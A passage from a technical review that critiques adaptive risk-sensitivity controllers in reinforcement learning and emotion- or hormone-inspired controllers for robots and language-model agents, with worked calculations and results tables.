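The agents with α at 0.5 and 0.75 had higher returns than ARA even though they fell more often. The robot earned up to 300 points for distance and lost 100 for a fall, so ARA must have earned less from walking, most likely because it covered less ground.

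Schubert and colleagues also compared e^(−u) with two other formulas, 1 − u and 1 − u². The exponential did much better on the four-legged robot, which they attribute to its sensitivity to small amounts of novelty. The formulas do not support that explanation:

| u | e^(−u) | 1 − u | 1 − u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.14 | −1 | −3 |

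The linear formula gives a lower α than the exponential at every level of novelty, so it is at least as sensitive. A more likely reason is that the exponential always gives a usable α, while both alternatives reach zero at u = 1, when the error is only average, and CVaR is undefined when α is zero or negative.

ARA can also keep an agent overly cautious. When the friction and mass of the four-legged robot stayed constant, the robot learned to walk in some runs but did much worse in others, which had lower values of α. An agent that avoids unfamiliar states never becomes familiar with them, so its caution persists, as it did in Shen's timid mice. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest combining ARA with other exploration methods.

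### Caution from the predicted spread of outcomes

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, built a controller, ART, for a 27.5-gram drone that has to reach a goal among obstacles. The drone senses obstacles with only four laser beams, so it can easily miss one. An implicit quantile network predicts the distribution of returns, and ART measures the spread of the lower half of that distribution:

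V = (2/N) Σ (qᵢ − median)²

where the sum runs over the lower half of N quantiles. ART therefore responds to predicted bad outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty), while ARA responds to unfamiliar states (epistemic uncertainty).

ART keeps two weights, one for boldness and one for caution. At each step it takes f, the change in V since the previous step, and applies

w₁′ = w₁ − ηf
w₂′ = w₂ + ηf

with η = 0.5. It then sets

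α = 0.1 + 0.9 · exp(w₁) / (exp(w₁) + exp(w₂))

so that α stays between 0.1 and 1. Suppose w₁ starts 2 above w₂, which makes α = 0.89. If V rises by 4, w₁ falls by 2 and w₂ rises by 2, and α drops to 0.21.

The weights add up successive changes in V, so the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last remain. If V returns to where it started, so does α, whatever happened in between. ART is therefore equivalent to a fixed formula that turns the current spread into a risk level, with no memory of earlier events. If the predicted spread is the same, a drone that has just had three near misses will be no more careful than one that has had none.

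Liu and colleagues tested ART in 100 simulated environments at each of three obstacle densities. With 12 obstacles, the results were:

| Setting | Success | Collisions | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 9.5 s |
| α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| ART | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

Here, lower values of α led to fewer collisions and slower flights, as a designer would expect. ART collided about as rarely as the most cautious setting and reached the goal much faster. It succeeded more often than α = 0.25, but the difference is too small to be reliable with 100 environments.

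In 15 real flights, ART had no collisions, the risk-neutral agent had five, and the agent with α = 0.1 had none but flew more slowly. Fifteen flights without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate as high as 18%. Every agent, including ART, got stuck in a U-shaped obstacle.

#### Later tests of the same rule

*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested ART on the drone task in three sets of 100 environments and found that it did no better than the best fixed setting, α = 0.5. ART succeeded 68.7% of the time and collided 6.0%, while the fixed setting succeeded 70.2% of the time and collided 6.2%. These differences are well within the noise. The results do not support an earlier survey of small drones, *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), which credits ART with higher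 success rates than fixed policies. ART may still save a designer the search for the best fixed α.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a boat that had to avoid obstacles in currents it could not sense. In the hardest version, success fell as the agent became more cautious, from 73% at α = 1 (risk-neutral) to 67% at 0.75, 43% at 0.5 and 17% at 0.25. ART reached 65%. A controller that lowered α near obstacles, a more direct sign of danger than predicted spread, reached 74%, about the same as the risk-neutral agent.

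One likely reason for the poor results at low α is that the network had learned the returns of a risk-neutral agent. Its quantiles predict the returns from taking an action now and acting risk-neutrally afterwards. An agent that chooses every action by CVaR follows a different policy from the one these predictions assume.

They also developed a training method that exposes the agent to a variety of preferences by putting random weights on the quantiles at each decision early in training, then gradually phasing them out. With the same risk-neutral rule after training, this method raised success in the hardest boat task from 73% to 83%. On the drone task, ART and the best fixed α both reached 84% with it. How the agent explored during training mattered more than how it set α afterwards.

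Even with this training, the boat collided 88% to 91% of the time at α = 0.25, depending on the difficulty. Leaving the area counted as a collision, so in some of these failures the boat may have gone out of bounds while keeping away from obstacles. At α = 0.5, the same agent succeeded 83% of the time in the hardest version. A controller that smoothly lowers α from 0.5 to 0.25 could therefore go from performing well to almost always failing, without any warning in its own signal.

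### Caution from disagreement among networks

DRL-ORA, by Wu and colleagues, adjusts how strongly the agent avoids actions whose average return it is unsure of. It trains an ensemble of networks, ten for the drone task, and each one learns a distribution of returns. The agent takes the average of each network's distribution, so it is risk-neutral about random outcomes. It then treats these averages as equally likely values and applies CVaR, the mean of the lowest fraction α of them. With five networks, an action's value is the lowest of the five estimates at α = 0.2 and their mean at α = 1.

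The controller scores each possible α by how much the resulting value changes from one step to the next:

lₜ(α) = |ρ_α(Xₜ) − ρ_α(Xₜ₊₁)|

where ρ_α is the CVaR at risk level α. It adds up these losses over time and picks the α that minimises

Σ lᵢ(α) − σα

where σ is a random number, always positive, that the algorithm draws afresh at each step. Choosing the option with the lowest total so far is called following the leader, and the random term makes this a perturbed-leader method. Without it, the choice could keep switching in response to whatever happened last.

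Take action C, which the agent had never tried and which five networks valued at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Suppose one update changes these estimates to 3, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 7, and another changes them to 3, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.5. The losses for three values of α are:

| | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second update | 0 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
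| Total minus σα, with σ = 2 | 0.60 | −0.53 | −1.20 |

Based on total losses alone, the controller would choose α = 0.6. With σ = 2, the average value in the experiments, it chooses α = 1. Because σ is never negative, the random term always pushes the controller toward bolder choices. Its effect is largest at the start, when the agent has few losses to add up.

The loss favours stable estimates and has no term for reward, collisions or the size of bad outcomes. If the lowest estimate stays constant while the others move, the controller will favour a low α, whether or not the action is dangerous. The ensemble's estimates can also all be wrong together. Even the lowest risk level would value the earlier action D at 7.9, when its true average was 3.

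#### The drone results

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on the same drone task, with 500 test runs at each density. The runs that neither reached the goal nor hit anything ran out of time.

| Method | 6 obstacles: success | 6 obstacles: collisions | 12 obstacles: success | 12 obstacles: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 0.5 | 70% | 15% | 48% | 32% |
| Fixed α = 1 | 74% | 10% | 52% | 25% |
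| ART | 73% | 15% | 54% | 25% |
| TOP | 78% | 5% | 60% | 26% |
| DRL-ORA | 81% | 13% | 64% | 28% |

They conclude that DRL-ORA outperforms all the other methods. At these densities it has the highest success rate, but not the lowest collision rate. With six obstacles, its lead over TOP in success is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. DRL-ORA collided in 13% of those runs and TOP in 5%, a difference of about 4.5 standard errors. With two obstacles, DRL-ORA succeeded in 92% of runs and collided in 6%, while TOP succeeded in 90% and collided in 1%. The standard errors cover only the variation between test runs, and retraining the agents could change the results further.

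The choice between DRL-ORA and TOP depends on how heavily collisions are penalized. With six obstacles, DRL-ORA has 3 more successes per 100 runs than TOP but also 8 more collisions. If running out of time carries no penalty, TOP is better when the penalty for a collision is more than three-eighths of the reward for a success. With 12 obstacles, DRL-ORA has 4 more successes and 2 more collisions, so TOP is better only if the penalty for a collision is more than twice the reward for a success.

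The table also conflicts with the results of Liu and colleagues, who reported 70% success and 15% collisions for ART with 12 obstacles, compared with 54% and 25% here. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduced collisions from 41% to 28% in their tests but raised them from 25% to 32% in Wu and colleagues' tests. If retraining on the same task can reverse the effect of α, a designer cannot assume that lowering it will make an agent safer.

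The best evidence for adapting α comes from a deterministic knapsack problem with 50 items of different values. When Wu and colleagues kept the ensemble but fixed α at 1, the agent learned more slowly at first than with the full method, so the ensemble alone doesn't explain the full method's early advantage. The result doesn't show that the controller's signal matters, because an agent that followed the same sequence of α values on a preset schedule might have done just as well.

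### What the regret bound guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove that DRL-ORA's expected regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Regret here is the controller's total loss minus the total loss of the best single α chosen in hindsight. Over 10,000 steps, the bound is on the order of 100, or 0.01 per step, and the per-step bound keeps shrinking as training continues.

The loss in this theorem is the step-to-step change in the agent's valuations, so the theorem guarantees that these valuations will be almost as stable as under the best fixed α. It does not guarantee a high reward or a low collision rate. For example, an agent whose networks had stopped learning would have no loss, and therefore no regret, even if it crashed often.

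The comparison also uses the estimates the agent actually produced. An agent with a different α would have taken different actions and learned different values, and the theorem does not cover that agent's performance.

Nor does the bound apply usefully to the experiments. The proof bounds the main part of the regret by

1/η + 2ηG²T

where η sets the size of the random term, whose average is 1/η, and G limits how fast the loss can change with α. With η = 1/√T, as in the proof, this grows with the square root of T. Over 10,000 steps, the random term would then average 100. The experiments used η = 0.5, for an average of 2, which turns the bound into 2 + G²T. That grows in proportion to T, so the average regret per step need not shrink at all. The controller may still have found a good α in practice, but the theorem is not evidence that it did.

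### Novelty, danger and early caution

ARA treats unfamiliar states as dangerous. Schubert and colleagues argue that an agent learns to avoid states where it fails, so those states become rare and their novelty error stays high. This is plausible late in training, but a robot that cannot yet walk falls over in most episodes, so at first the states around a fall are among the most familiar it has. ARA would then make the agent take more risk in those states and less in new ones where it might have balanced. The agent can still learn to avoid falling, because its predicted returns include the penalty, but ARA's adjustment of α would hinder this learning.

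A low α also makes the agent rely on its predictions where they are least trustworthy. In a state the agent has never visited, these predictions are largely guesses, so averaging the lowest of them, as ARA does, is cautious only if they happen to include bad outcomes.

Exploration bonuses reward novelty instead of penalising it, so the earlier agent with a bonus preferred the untried action C to action A, which gives a certain 5 points. An agent that applies CVaR at α = 0.4 across the five networks values C at 3 and prefers A. C's true average is 3, so caution is right here, and the optimistic agent loses an average of 2 points each time it tries C until its estimates come down. If the true average were 8, the cautious agent would lose an average of 3 points each time it chose A. An optimistic agent tends to correct its errors because it tries the actions it overrates, but a pessimistic agent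 may never collect the data that would correct its estimates. This is a reason to explore in a simulator, but it does not hold where the first mistake could destroy the robot.

Wu and colleagues' results are mixed on whether an agent should start out cautious. In their opening example, an agent learned to balance a pole on a cart. The best schedule they tried raised α from 0.1 to 0.9 and then lowered it again, which they explain by the need for caution in an unknown environment. On the drone and knapsack tasks, however, DRL-ORA began with a high α and lowered it later, which they explain by the need to learn about the environment. On the pole task, DRL-ORA kept α high throughout and outperformed that schedule.

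The two settings differ slightly because the schedule applied α to random returns, while DRL-ORA applies it to disagreement among networks. DRL-ORA also starts every α at its maximum, and its random term favours high values most strongly at the beginning. Some of the early boldness is therefore built into the algorithm and isn't evidence of what the tasks require. ART's drone also started at α = 1 because, according to Liu and colleagues, it did not yet know the environment. Schubert and colleagues give the same reason for starting cautiously.

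### Realised losses and the chosen risk level

If α = 0.1 means that an agent focuses on the worst tenth of outcomes, an evaluator can check whether it predicts them correctly. After 1,000 episodes, the average of the 100 lowest returns should be close to the CVaR that the agent predicted at the start. Schubert et al., Liu et al. and Wu et al. do not report this comparison. Schubert et al. come closest, comparing the agent's estimated values with the highest returns it obtained. ARA's estimates were among the most accurate, but the comparison gives little information about the worst outcomes.

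A controller that changes α at every step makes the check harder to define, because no single fraction describes the whole episode. The evaluator would have to record the predicted CVaR at each step, group the steps by α, and compare each group's predictions with the returns that followed. The designer could also ignore α and count failures directly. DRL-ORA's collision rate rose from 6% with two obstacles to 13% with six and 28% with twelve. Its rule for setting α does not use the number of collisions, so the rate could have stayed steady only by chance.

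## Controllers modelled on moods, hormones and neuromodulators

ARA, ART and DRL-ORA each use a statistical measure to set a single risk level. Other designers model their controllers on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that spread widely through the brain and change how large numbers of neurons respond and learn. These controllers keep a few internal numbers, often named after emotions or hormones, and may use them to adjust several settings at once.

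### The source theories

In 2002, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya matched four neuromodulators to quantities in reinforcement learning. Dopamine corresponds to the temporal difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected and negative when they turn out worse. Acetylcholine corresponds to the learning rate, noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) to how randomly the agent chooses, and serotonin to the discount factor.

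Lee, Liebana Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, built an agent on part of this mapping. They left serotonin out because they found too little consistent evidence about what it signals. Their agent sets

learning rate = E / (E + A)
temperature = average E over the available actions

where E is epistemic uncertainty (the variance of an ensemble's estimates) and A is aleatoric uncertainty (the variance of the returns). Take action B, which pays 0 or 10. Its A is 25, and after a thousand tries its E is about 0.02, so the agent has almost stopped learning about it. If the payouts changed and E rose to 25, the learning rate would jump to 0.5.

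The agent played a five-armed slot machine whose payouts changed from time to time. Over 210 runs, the learning rate and temperature rose after each change and then fell. The agent did worse than two simpler methods just after a change but better later, and it lost less reward overall. Versions that received the true uncertainties did better still, which suggests that errors in the agent's uncertainty estimates worsened its performance. The scale of the rewards affects behaviour, as it does in soft actor-critic with a fixed temperature, but here scaling up the rewards makes the agent choose more randomly, because the temperature grows with the square of the rewards.

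Mood has its own theory. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood reflects whether recent outcomes have been better or worse than expected, and that it changes how rewarding the next outcome seems. *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024) writes the update as

m′ = tanh(m + c(r − Q − m))

where m is mood, Q is the expected reward and c is a step size. A reward r then counts as r × fᵐ. With f = 2, a reward of 10 counts as 14.1 in a good mood (m = 0.5) and 7.1 in a bad one (m = −0.5). This can speed up learning when outcomes are linked. A forager who finds more fruit than expected on three trees has reason to raise expectations for the fourth. But *The pursuit of happiness* warns that adjusting rewards in this relative way can also make an agent's evaluations unstable.

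Evidence suggests that people's moods follow surprises. In every dataset in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, the gap between a gamble's outcome and its expected value influenced momentary mood more than the expected value did. Mood in this sense differs from confidence. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and expects to do so has a mood near zero, and so does one that always fails and expects to fail.

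A third theory, active inference, describes an agent that chooses plans by their expected free energy G, which is lower for plans likely to bring preferred outcomes or resolve uncertainty. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* gives the probability of each plan as proportional to

exp(−w · G)

where w is the precision, or confidence, of the agent's beliefs about what to do. If two plans have G = 2 and G = 3, the agent favours the better one with a probability of 73% at w = 1 and 98% at w = 4. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, link precision to dopamine. They scanned people's brains while they decided how long to hold out for a high offer, at the risk of losing everything.

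A high precision, w, means the agent is sure which plan is better, not that the plan is likely to succeed. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe precision as confidence that a plan will lead to desired outcomes, but the formula uses only differences in G. Plans with G = 20 and G = 21 would therefore get the same 73% and 27%, even if both were nearly hopeless.

The meaning of "policy precision" also varies between papers. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) describes it as an average of G that reaches its maximum of 0 when the agent is certain what to do, whereas w = 0 in the formula above would make every plan equally likely.

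### Stress, curiosity and confidence in EILS

Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, adds a controller with three internal numbers to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Stress is a running average of bad surprises, and it raises the learning rate:

stress′ = 0.95 × stress + 0.05 × max(0, −δ)
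learning rate = 0.0003 × (1 + 5 tanh(stress))

A stress of 0.2 roughly doubles the learning rate. At 3.5 the rate is at its maximum, six times the base value.

Curiosity is a running average of the squared error e² of a network that predicts the next state. It sets the weight on random behaviour:

curiosity′ = 0.99 × curiosity + 0.01 × e²
entropy weight = 0.1 × sigmoid(set point − curiosity)

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a set point of 1, a curiosity of 0 gives a weight of 0.073 and a curiosity of 3 gives 0.012. The agent therefore acts more randomly when its surroundings are predictable, which Tiwari compares to boredom. But Tiwari's discussion of the results describes the opposite, with the entropy weight falling once the agent has learned how a region works.

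The third number, confidence, depends on how much the agent's value estimates have varied over the last 50 steps:

φ = 1 / (1 + Var V)
clip range = 0.2 × (1 − kφ)

PPO's clip range limits policy updates. At 0.2, raising an action's probability from 50% to more than 60% in one round of updates does not improve the training objective any further. If k is 0.5, full confidence halves the clip range to 0.1, so the agent changes its policy more slowly.

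#### Recovery after a change in gravity

Tiwari trained agents for 500 episodes to balance a pole on a cart, then roughly tripled gravity and doubled the pole's mass without telling the agents. EILS recovered in 45 episodes and succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for ordinary PPO, which never recovered. In a maze with a single distant reward, EILS succeeded 88.7% of the time and PPO 12.4%. PPO with a random network distillation bonus reached 25.1% on the pole task and 55.2% in the maze. These figures are averages over five runs.

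The comparison on the pole task is unfair to PPO. A schedule had reduced PPO's learning rate to 0.00001 by the time gravity changed, while stress raised the rate in EILS to about 0.0018, or 180 times as high. An agent that has almost stopped learning can't adapt, whatever its design. Tiwari doesn't report the obvious control, which is PPO with a constant learning rate of 0.0003 or 0.0018.

Tiwari reports that EILS also failed when stress had no effect on the learning rate. That would be good evidence that adjusting the rate in response to stress helps if this version kept a constant rate of 0.0003, but Tiwari gives no figures for this version.

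Stress also stayed near 4 after the agent recovered. At that level the learning rate is still six times its base value, so the controller effectively raised the rate to its maximum and left it there. Tiwari attributes this to the new environment being less predictable. If so, stress responds to noise as well as to change. For example, if an agent always chooses action B and correctly values it at 5, half of its outcomes are still 5 points worse than expected. Its stress therefore averages 2.5 and its learning rate stays at 5.9 times the base value, although it has nothing left to learn. Lee and colleagues' rule would bring the rate close to zero here because it separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Tiwari acknowledges that an agent with a strong stress response may mistake noise for a change in the environment.

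#### Why φ is not a probability of success

An agent that fails every time learns to expect failure, so its value estimates settle near zero and stop varying. As a result, φ approaches 1 and the clip range narrows. Stress does not counteract this, because an expected failure produces no negative surprise. EILS can therefore respond to the first few failures after a change, but it responds to long, steady failure in the same way as it does to mastery.

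An agent that is certain to succeed can also have a very low φ. Suppose it is sure to collect 100 points at the end of a 50-step walk, with γ = 0.99. Its value estimates rise from about 61 to 100 on the way, their variance is 131, and φ is 0.008.

The value of φ also depends on the units of reward. A variance of 0.25 gives φ = 0.80. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the variance becomes 25 and φ falls to 0.04, even though the agent's chance of success has not changed. Tiwari suggests that a language model could look up information whenever φ is low, but that would require φ to track errors, and the experiments do not compare φ with success rates.

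### Three scalars for impulse and caution

Fumarola and Ruan, in *Mood Manifolds*, added three adjustable numbers to an ordinary actor-critic agent. They presented the work in 2025 under the title *Mood Swings*. The first number, named after serotonin, is a penalty for being near danger:

r′ = r − (danger weight) × danger(s′)

In the maze game Pac-Mind, danger is 1/(1 + distance to the nearest threatening ghost). At a weight of 1, the agent loses a quarter of a point per step when a ghost is three cells away, while a food pellet is worth one point. The agent computes its temporal difference error from r′, then multiplies the error by a "dopamine" gain before learning from it. The last number, also named after serotonin, is an entropy weight.

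They trained agents with 36 combinations of these numbers in Pac-Mind and also tested four main settings in MiniHack, a game with rooms full of lava and spikes:

| Setting (gain, entropy weight, danger weight) | Pac-Mind return | Pac-Mind collisions | MiniHack return | MiniHack deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1, 0, 0) | 134 | 2.1% | 94 | 4.1% |
| High dopamine (4, 0, 0) | 155 | 4.2% | 116 | 12.3% |
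| High serotonin (1, 0.05, 1) | 124 | 0.7% | 85 | 1.3% |
| Mixed (4, 0.05, 1) | 142 | 1.8% | 105 | 4.9% |

Across all 36 settings in Pac-Mind, agents with higher returns also collided more often (rank correlation 0.91). In further tests, the danger penalty alone cut collisions to 0.7%, while the entropy weight alone left them at 2.5%, slightly above the baseline. The extra safety therefore came from a hand-written penalty that used the exact positions of the ghosts. An agent without that information would first have to learn what is dangerous.

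The effect of the dopamine gain is harder to explain. Fumarola and Ruan trained their agents with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every error by 4 should make little difference when the entropy weight is 0. They also capped the size of the gradients, which could explain part of the effect, but they do not discuss the issue.

Fumarola and Ruan describe the three numbers as a way to switch an agent's behaviour instantly, without changing its network. Their main results don't test this, because they come from separate agents, each trained from scratch on one setting for 50,000 episodes. The numbers also appear only in the learning updates, so changing them after learning stops cannot affect what the agent does. One plot shows an agent becoming more cautious within tens of steps of a switch, with no updates to its weights. Fumarola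 and Ruan label the plot "illustrative", and their published algorithm could not produce that result.

The experiments don't adjust the three numbers from experience either, so the system is not yet a state-based controller. Fumarola and Ruan leave that for future work.

### Emotional states in language-model agents

Gubernaut, a controller for language-model agents, is meant to keep them calm when users are abusive. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, describes how it works. A small language model reads each message and gives it an intensity I from 0 to 1 and a valence v from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). The controller then computes

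P = I × max(0, −v)
arousal ← clip(arousal + gP − d)

where g and d are constants and the clip keeps arousal within fixed limits. Sharma has not published the constants. With g = 0.3 and d = 0.1, an insult with I = 0.8 and v = −0.9 would raise arousal by about 0.12. Four in a row would bring it to 0.46, and each friendly message after that would lower it by 0.1.

When arousal is high or a single message is hostile enough, the controller lowers the sampling temperature and instructs the main model to respond to the evidence without mirroring hostility. Other instructions apply when the conversation gets stuck in a loop or the user calms down.

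Sharma tested Gubernaut with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Each model wrote replies with and without the controller, and all four models rated how reactive every reply was on a five-point scale. Replies written with the controller were rated calmer in 15 of the 16 pairings of writer and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. Averaged over the judges, the improvement was 1.48 points for Gemini, 0.61 for Claude, 0.47 for Grok and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, whose replies were already calm without the controller.

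The 16 pairings are not independent tests, since the judges scored the same four sets of replies, but they make it less likely that the result reflects one judge's taste.

More seriously, the model without the controller received only an ordinary assistant prompt, while Gubernaut's default instruction already asks for calm, so the experiment can't separate the controller's effect from the instruction's. The 15-of-16 result also comes from single messages, where arousal has no time to build up. Sharma did find calmer replies in ten-turn conversations, but again without a comparison against a fixed instruction to stay calm. Sharma calls that comparison the most important next experiment.

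Sharma argues that a fixed instruction could not reproduce Gubernaut's recovery, in which arousal builds during an attack and falls once the user apologises. Arousal falls because P in the formula is 0 for any message that isn't hostile. A language model with a fixed instruction has no arousal variable, but it can read the whole conversation, so its replies may also change when the user apologises. Only the missing experiment can show whether the controller does this better.

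The controller receives only numbers, so a user cannot inject instructions into it directly. But the numbers come from a model that reads the user's text, and Sharma notes that an attack in a warm tone can score as friendly. The agent in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) uses a fixed sentiment lexicon instead of an appraising model. This agent tracks valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), but computes all three from the same sentiment scores.

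Gubernaut's judges did not score whether the replies were correct. The results concern the agent's tone and do not show whether the controller changes the agent's accuracy, confidence or willingness to take risks.

#### Hormones that decide when to stop reasoning

S-AI is a family of designs that use "hormones" to coordinate specialised modules. An earlier version used a confidence hormone to choose between responding and abstaining. Slaoui (2026), in *S-AI-Recursive*, extends the idea to a system that revises its answer in a loop. One hormone, Clarifine, rises as errors and uncertainty fall, and another, Confusionin, stays high while the problem is unresolved. The loop stops when three conditions hold together:

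change in the system's state ≤ ε
Clarifine ≥ 0.50
Confusionin ≤ its own threshold

If they never hold together, the loop ends at a fixed maximum number of steps.

On mazes where the process converged, this rule cut the average number of steps from 20 to 11.31 while solving the same number of mazes. Slaoui also tested cases where the state stops changing before the problem is solved. In these cases, a rule based only on changes in the state stopped too early, while Clarifine kept the loop going. With random noise added to the observations, the hormones gave no such advantage. So the hormones are useful when they carry information that the change in state does not.

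Slaoui first set the Clarifine threshold at 0.70 but lowered it after finding that, with the default settings, the hormone could never settle that high. A level of 0.70 therefore can't be read as a 70% chance that the answer is right. An evaluator would first need to calibrate the level against the share of correct answers. A simpler rule, such as stopping when the uncertainty of the output falls below a threshold, would also be a useful comparison. Slaoui does not claim that the system outperforms independently trained models.

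#### Imposing an emotion from inside or outside

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used activation steering to impose emotional states on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They compared the model's internal activity on the same task under different emotional labels to find features linked to valence, arousal and dominance, then steered along those features. They also tested an agent with separate modules for planning, deciding and executing.

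The agent's success rate peaked at moderate levels of dominance, arousal and valence, and fell toward either extreme. Compared with the neutral state, the best setting raised success by 28.0% for dominance, 16.7% for arousal and 16.0% for valence. The agent revised its plans less often at moderately high arousal. The executing module changed least.

They also measured how often the deciding module chose the candidate answer to which the executing module had assigned the highest confidence. This happened 42.4% more often at moderately positive settings than in negative states. An imposed state can therefore change whether an agent acts on its confidence, but they do not report whether that confidence was calibrated.

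An inverted U could arise because a strong push in any direction disrupts the model. Sun and colleagues have some evidence against this, since pushing randomly chosen features had much less effect on a logic test. The size of the gains is less certain because they picked the best of several settings after seeing the results, and choosing this way would produce some apparent improvement over neutral by chance alone. The experimenters also fixed the states, so these didn't respond to the agent's successes or failures.

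An emotional scene in the prompt seems to affect choices less than steering does. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) tested agents on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn by trial and error which decks pay best over time. The induced emotions did not significantly bias the agents' choices on average. These results are compatible with the steering experiment, because a prompt may change a model's internal activity much less than steering does.

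### When behaviour stops following confidence

Most of these controllers assume that changing an internal state will change behaviour predictably. Experiments on people suggest that a run of early success can weaken that link. In *Confidence Freeze* (Zhang and He, 2026), 99 people first completed ten practice trials, in which one group won 90% of the time and the other 60%. They then completed 50 trials of choosing between two options, one of which won 70% of the time and the other 30%. These win rates swapped between the options four times. Participants rated their confidence every three trials.

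After the first swap, people with the lucky start had an average of 3.2 losses before they switched, compared with 1.8 for the others. After losses where confidence had dropped by at least two points on a seven-point scale, the lucky group stuck with the same option 38% of the time and the other group 12%. Zhang and He call this pattern a "confidence freeze". In two further experiments, showing people their recent results reduced the lucky group's rate to 18%, and prompting them to pause and reflect reduced it to 14%.

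Sticking with an option after a drop in confidence can still be sensible. Someone who is 95% sure of having the better option should be 89% sure after one loss, 78% after two and 60% after three. The other option looks better only after a fourth loss, when confidence falls to 39%. Someone who starts at 70% should be indifferent after one loss and switch after two. Early success could therefore make people persist by making them more certain, and some of the "frozen" choices may have been sensible. A stronger test would compare how well confidence predicted switching in the two groups of the first experiment. Zhang and He report such comparisons only between people who did and did not get one of the remedies.

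The paper also contains errors that make its exact figures unreliable. The abstract gives 6.2 losses where the results give 3.2, and 34% where they give 38%. Some statistics are unfilled placeholders. Drops of two points or more occurred on only 2.6% of trials during losing streaks.

Zhang and He fitted a model with a "stickiness" term, a preference for repeating the last choice whatever its value, and found that stickiness was higher in the lucky group. An artificial agent with such a term could correctly lower its confidence after a change and still repeat the failing action. A calibration test would not detect this. An evaluator would have to give the agent a run of successes, change the task, and check whether the agent stops repeating the old action as its confidence falls.

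### The case for biological design

The practical argument for these controllers is that a few signals can adjust a whole agent quickly and with little computation, and that these signals are easy to log and inspect. Tiwari reports that EILS trained only 4% more slowly than ordinary PPO. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) makes the biological argument, describing moods as regulators that balance exploration and exploitation according to how informative, safe or risky the environment seems.

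There is some evidence that useful controllers can come to resemble biological ones. *NeuMoSync* (2026) describes a system that learns its own modulating signals. On two image-classification tests, one of these signals rose at the start of each new task and then settled, much as noradrenaline responds to novelty.

However, biology does not determine which signal should control which setting. Designers have assigned the same chemicals to quite different jobs, including those who built the memory system in *ZenBrain* (2026):

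| Source | Dopamine | Noradrenaline | Serotonin | Acetylcholine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doya | Prediction error | Randomness of choice | Discount factor | Learning rate |
| *ZenBrain* | Exploration | Learning rate | Patience in consolidating memories | Attention to new information |
| Fumarola and Ruan | Size of the learning signal | – | Randomness and danger penalty | – |
| Tiwari | – | Learning rate | – | – |
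| Schwartenbeck and colleagues | Precision over plans | – | – | – |

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, notes that when an agent's internal condition worsens, a designer could make its choices less random, to avoid risk, or more random, to search for a way out, and there are biological models for both.

A global signal also affects parts of the network that don't need to change. If a robot that works in two rooms starts failing in one, stress in EILS raises the learning rate for the whole network, which could damage what the robot has learned about the other room. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) argues that purely global mechanisms cannot explain how quickly animals switch between distinct strategies. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) reports that dopamine signals vary between brain regions and are more diverse than a single prediction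 error, so even dopamine may be less global than these designs assume.

Stronger baselines would settle much of this. EILS needs a comparison with a constant learning rate, and Gubernaut needs one with a fixed instruction. For any controller that changes its settings over time, an experimenter could also record the settings from one run and replay them in a new agent. If the new agent did just as well, the controller would have found a good schedule, but its response to events would have added nothing. Of the studies described here, Lee and colleagues' comes closest to a fair test, because it compared their agent with established methods and with versions given the true uncertainties.

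Candia-Rivera lists calibrated uncertainty among four measurable requirements for self-regulating agents. Tiwari, Fumarola and Ruan, Sharma, and Slaoui do not report a calibration test. A simple one for EILS would compare φ with success rates before and after gravity changes.

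## Controllers that hold the error rate at a chosen level

Some controllers adjust an agent's risk level in response to its failures, and their long-run error rate provably approaches a target the operator chooses. ARA, ART and DRL-ORA adjust the risk level without counting failures, so the rate of bad outcomes can settle at any value. The failure-based controllers grew out of conformal prediction, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed over several decades.

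### Prediction sets with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into sets of answers that contain the truth at a chosen rate. The simplest version needs some past cases with known answers that the model did not train on. Suppose an agent predicts how long jobs will take, and its operator will accept an interval that misses the true time in 10% of cases. The procedure has three steps:

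1. Score each of 99 past jobs by the size of the prediction error in minutes.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 12 minutes.
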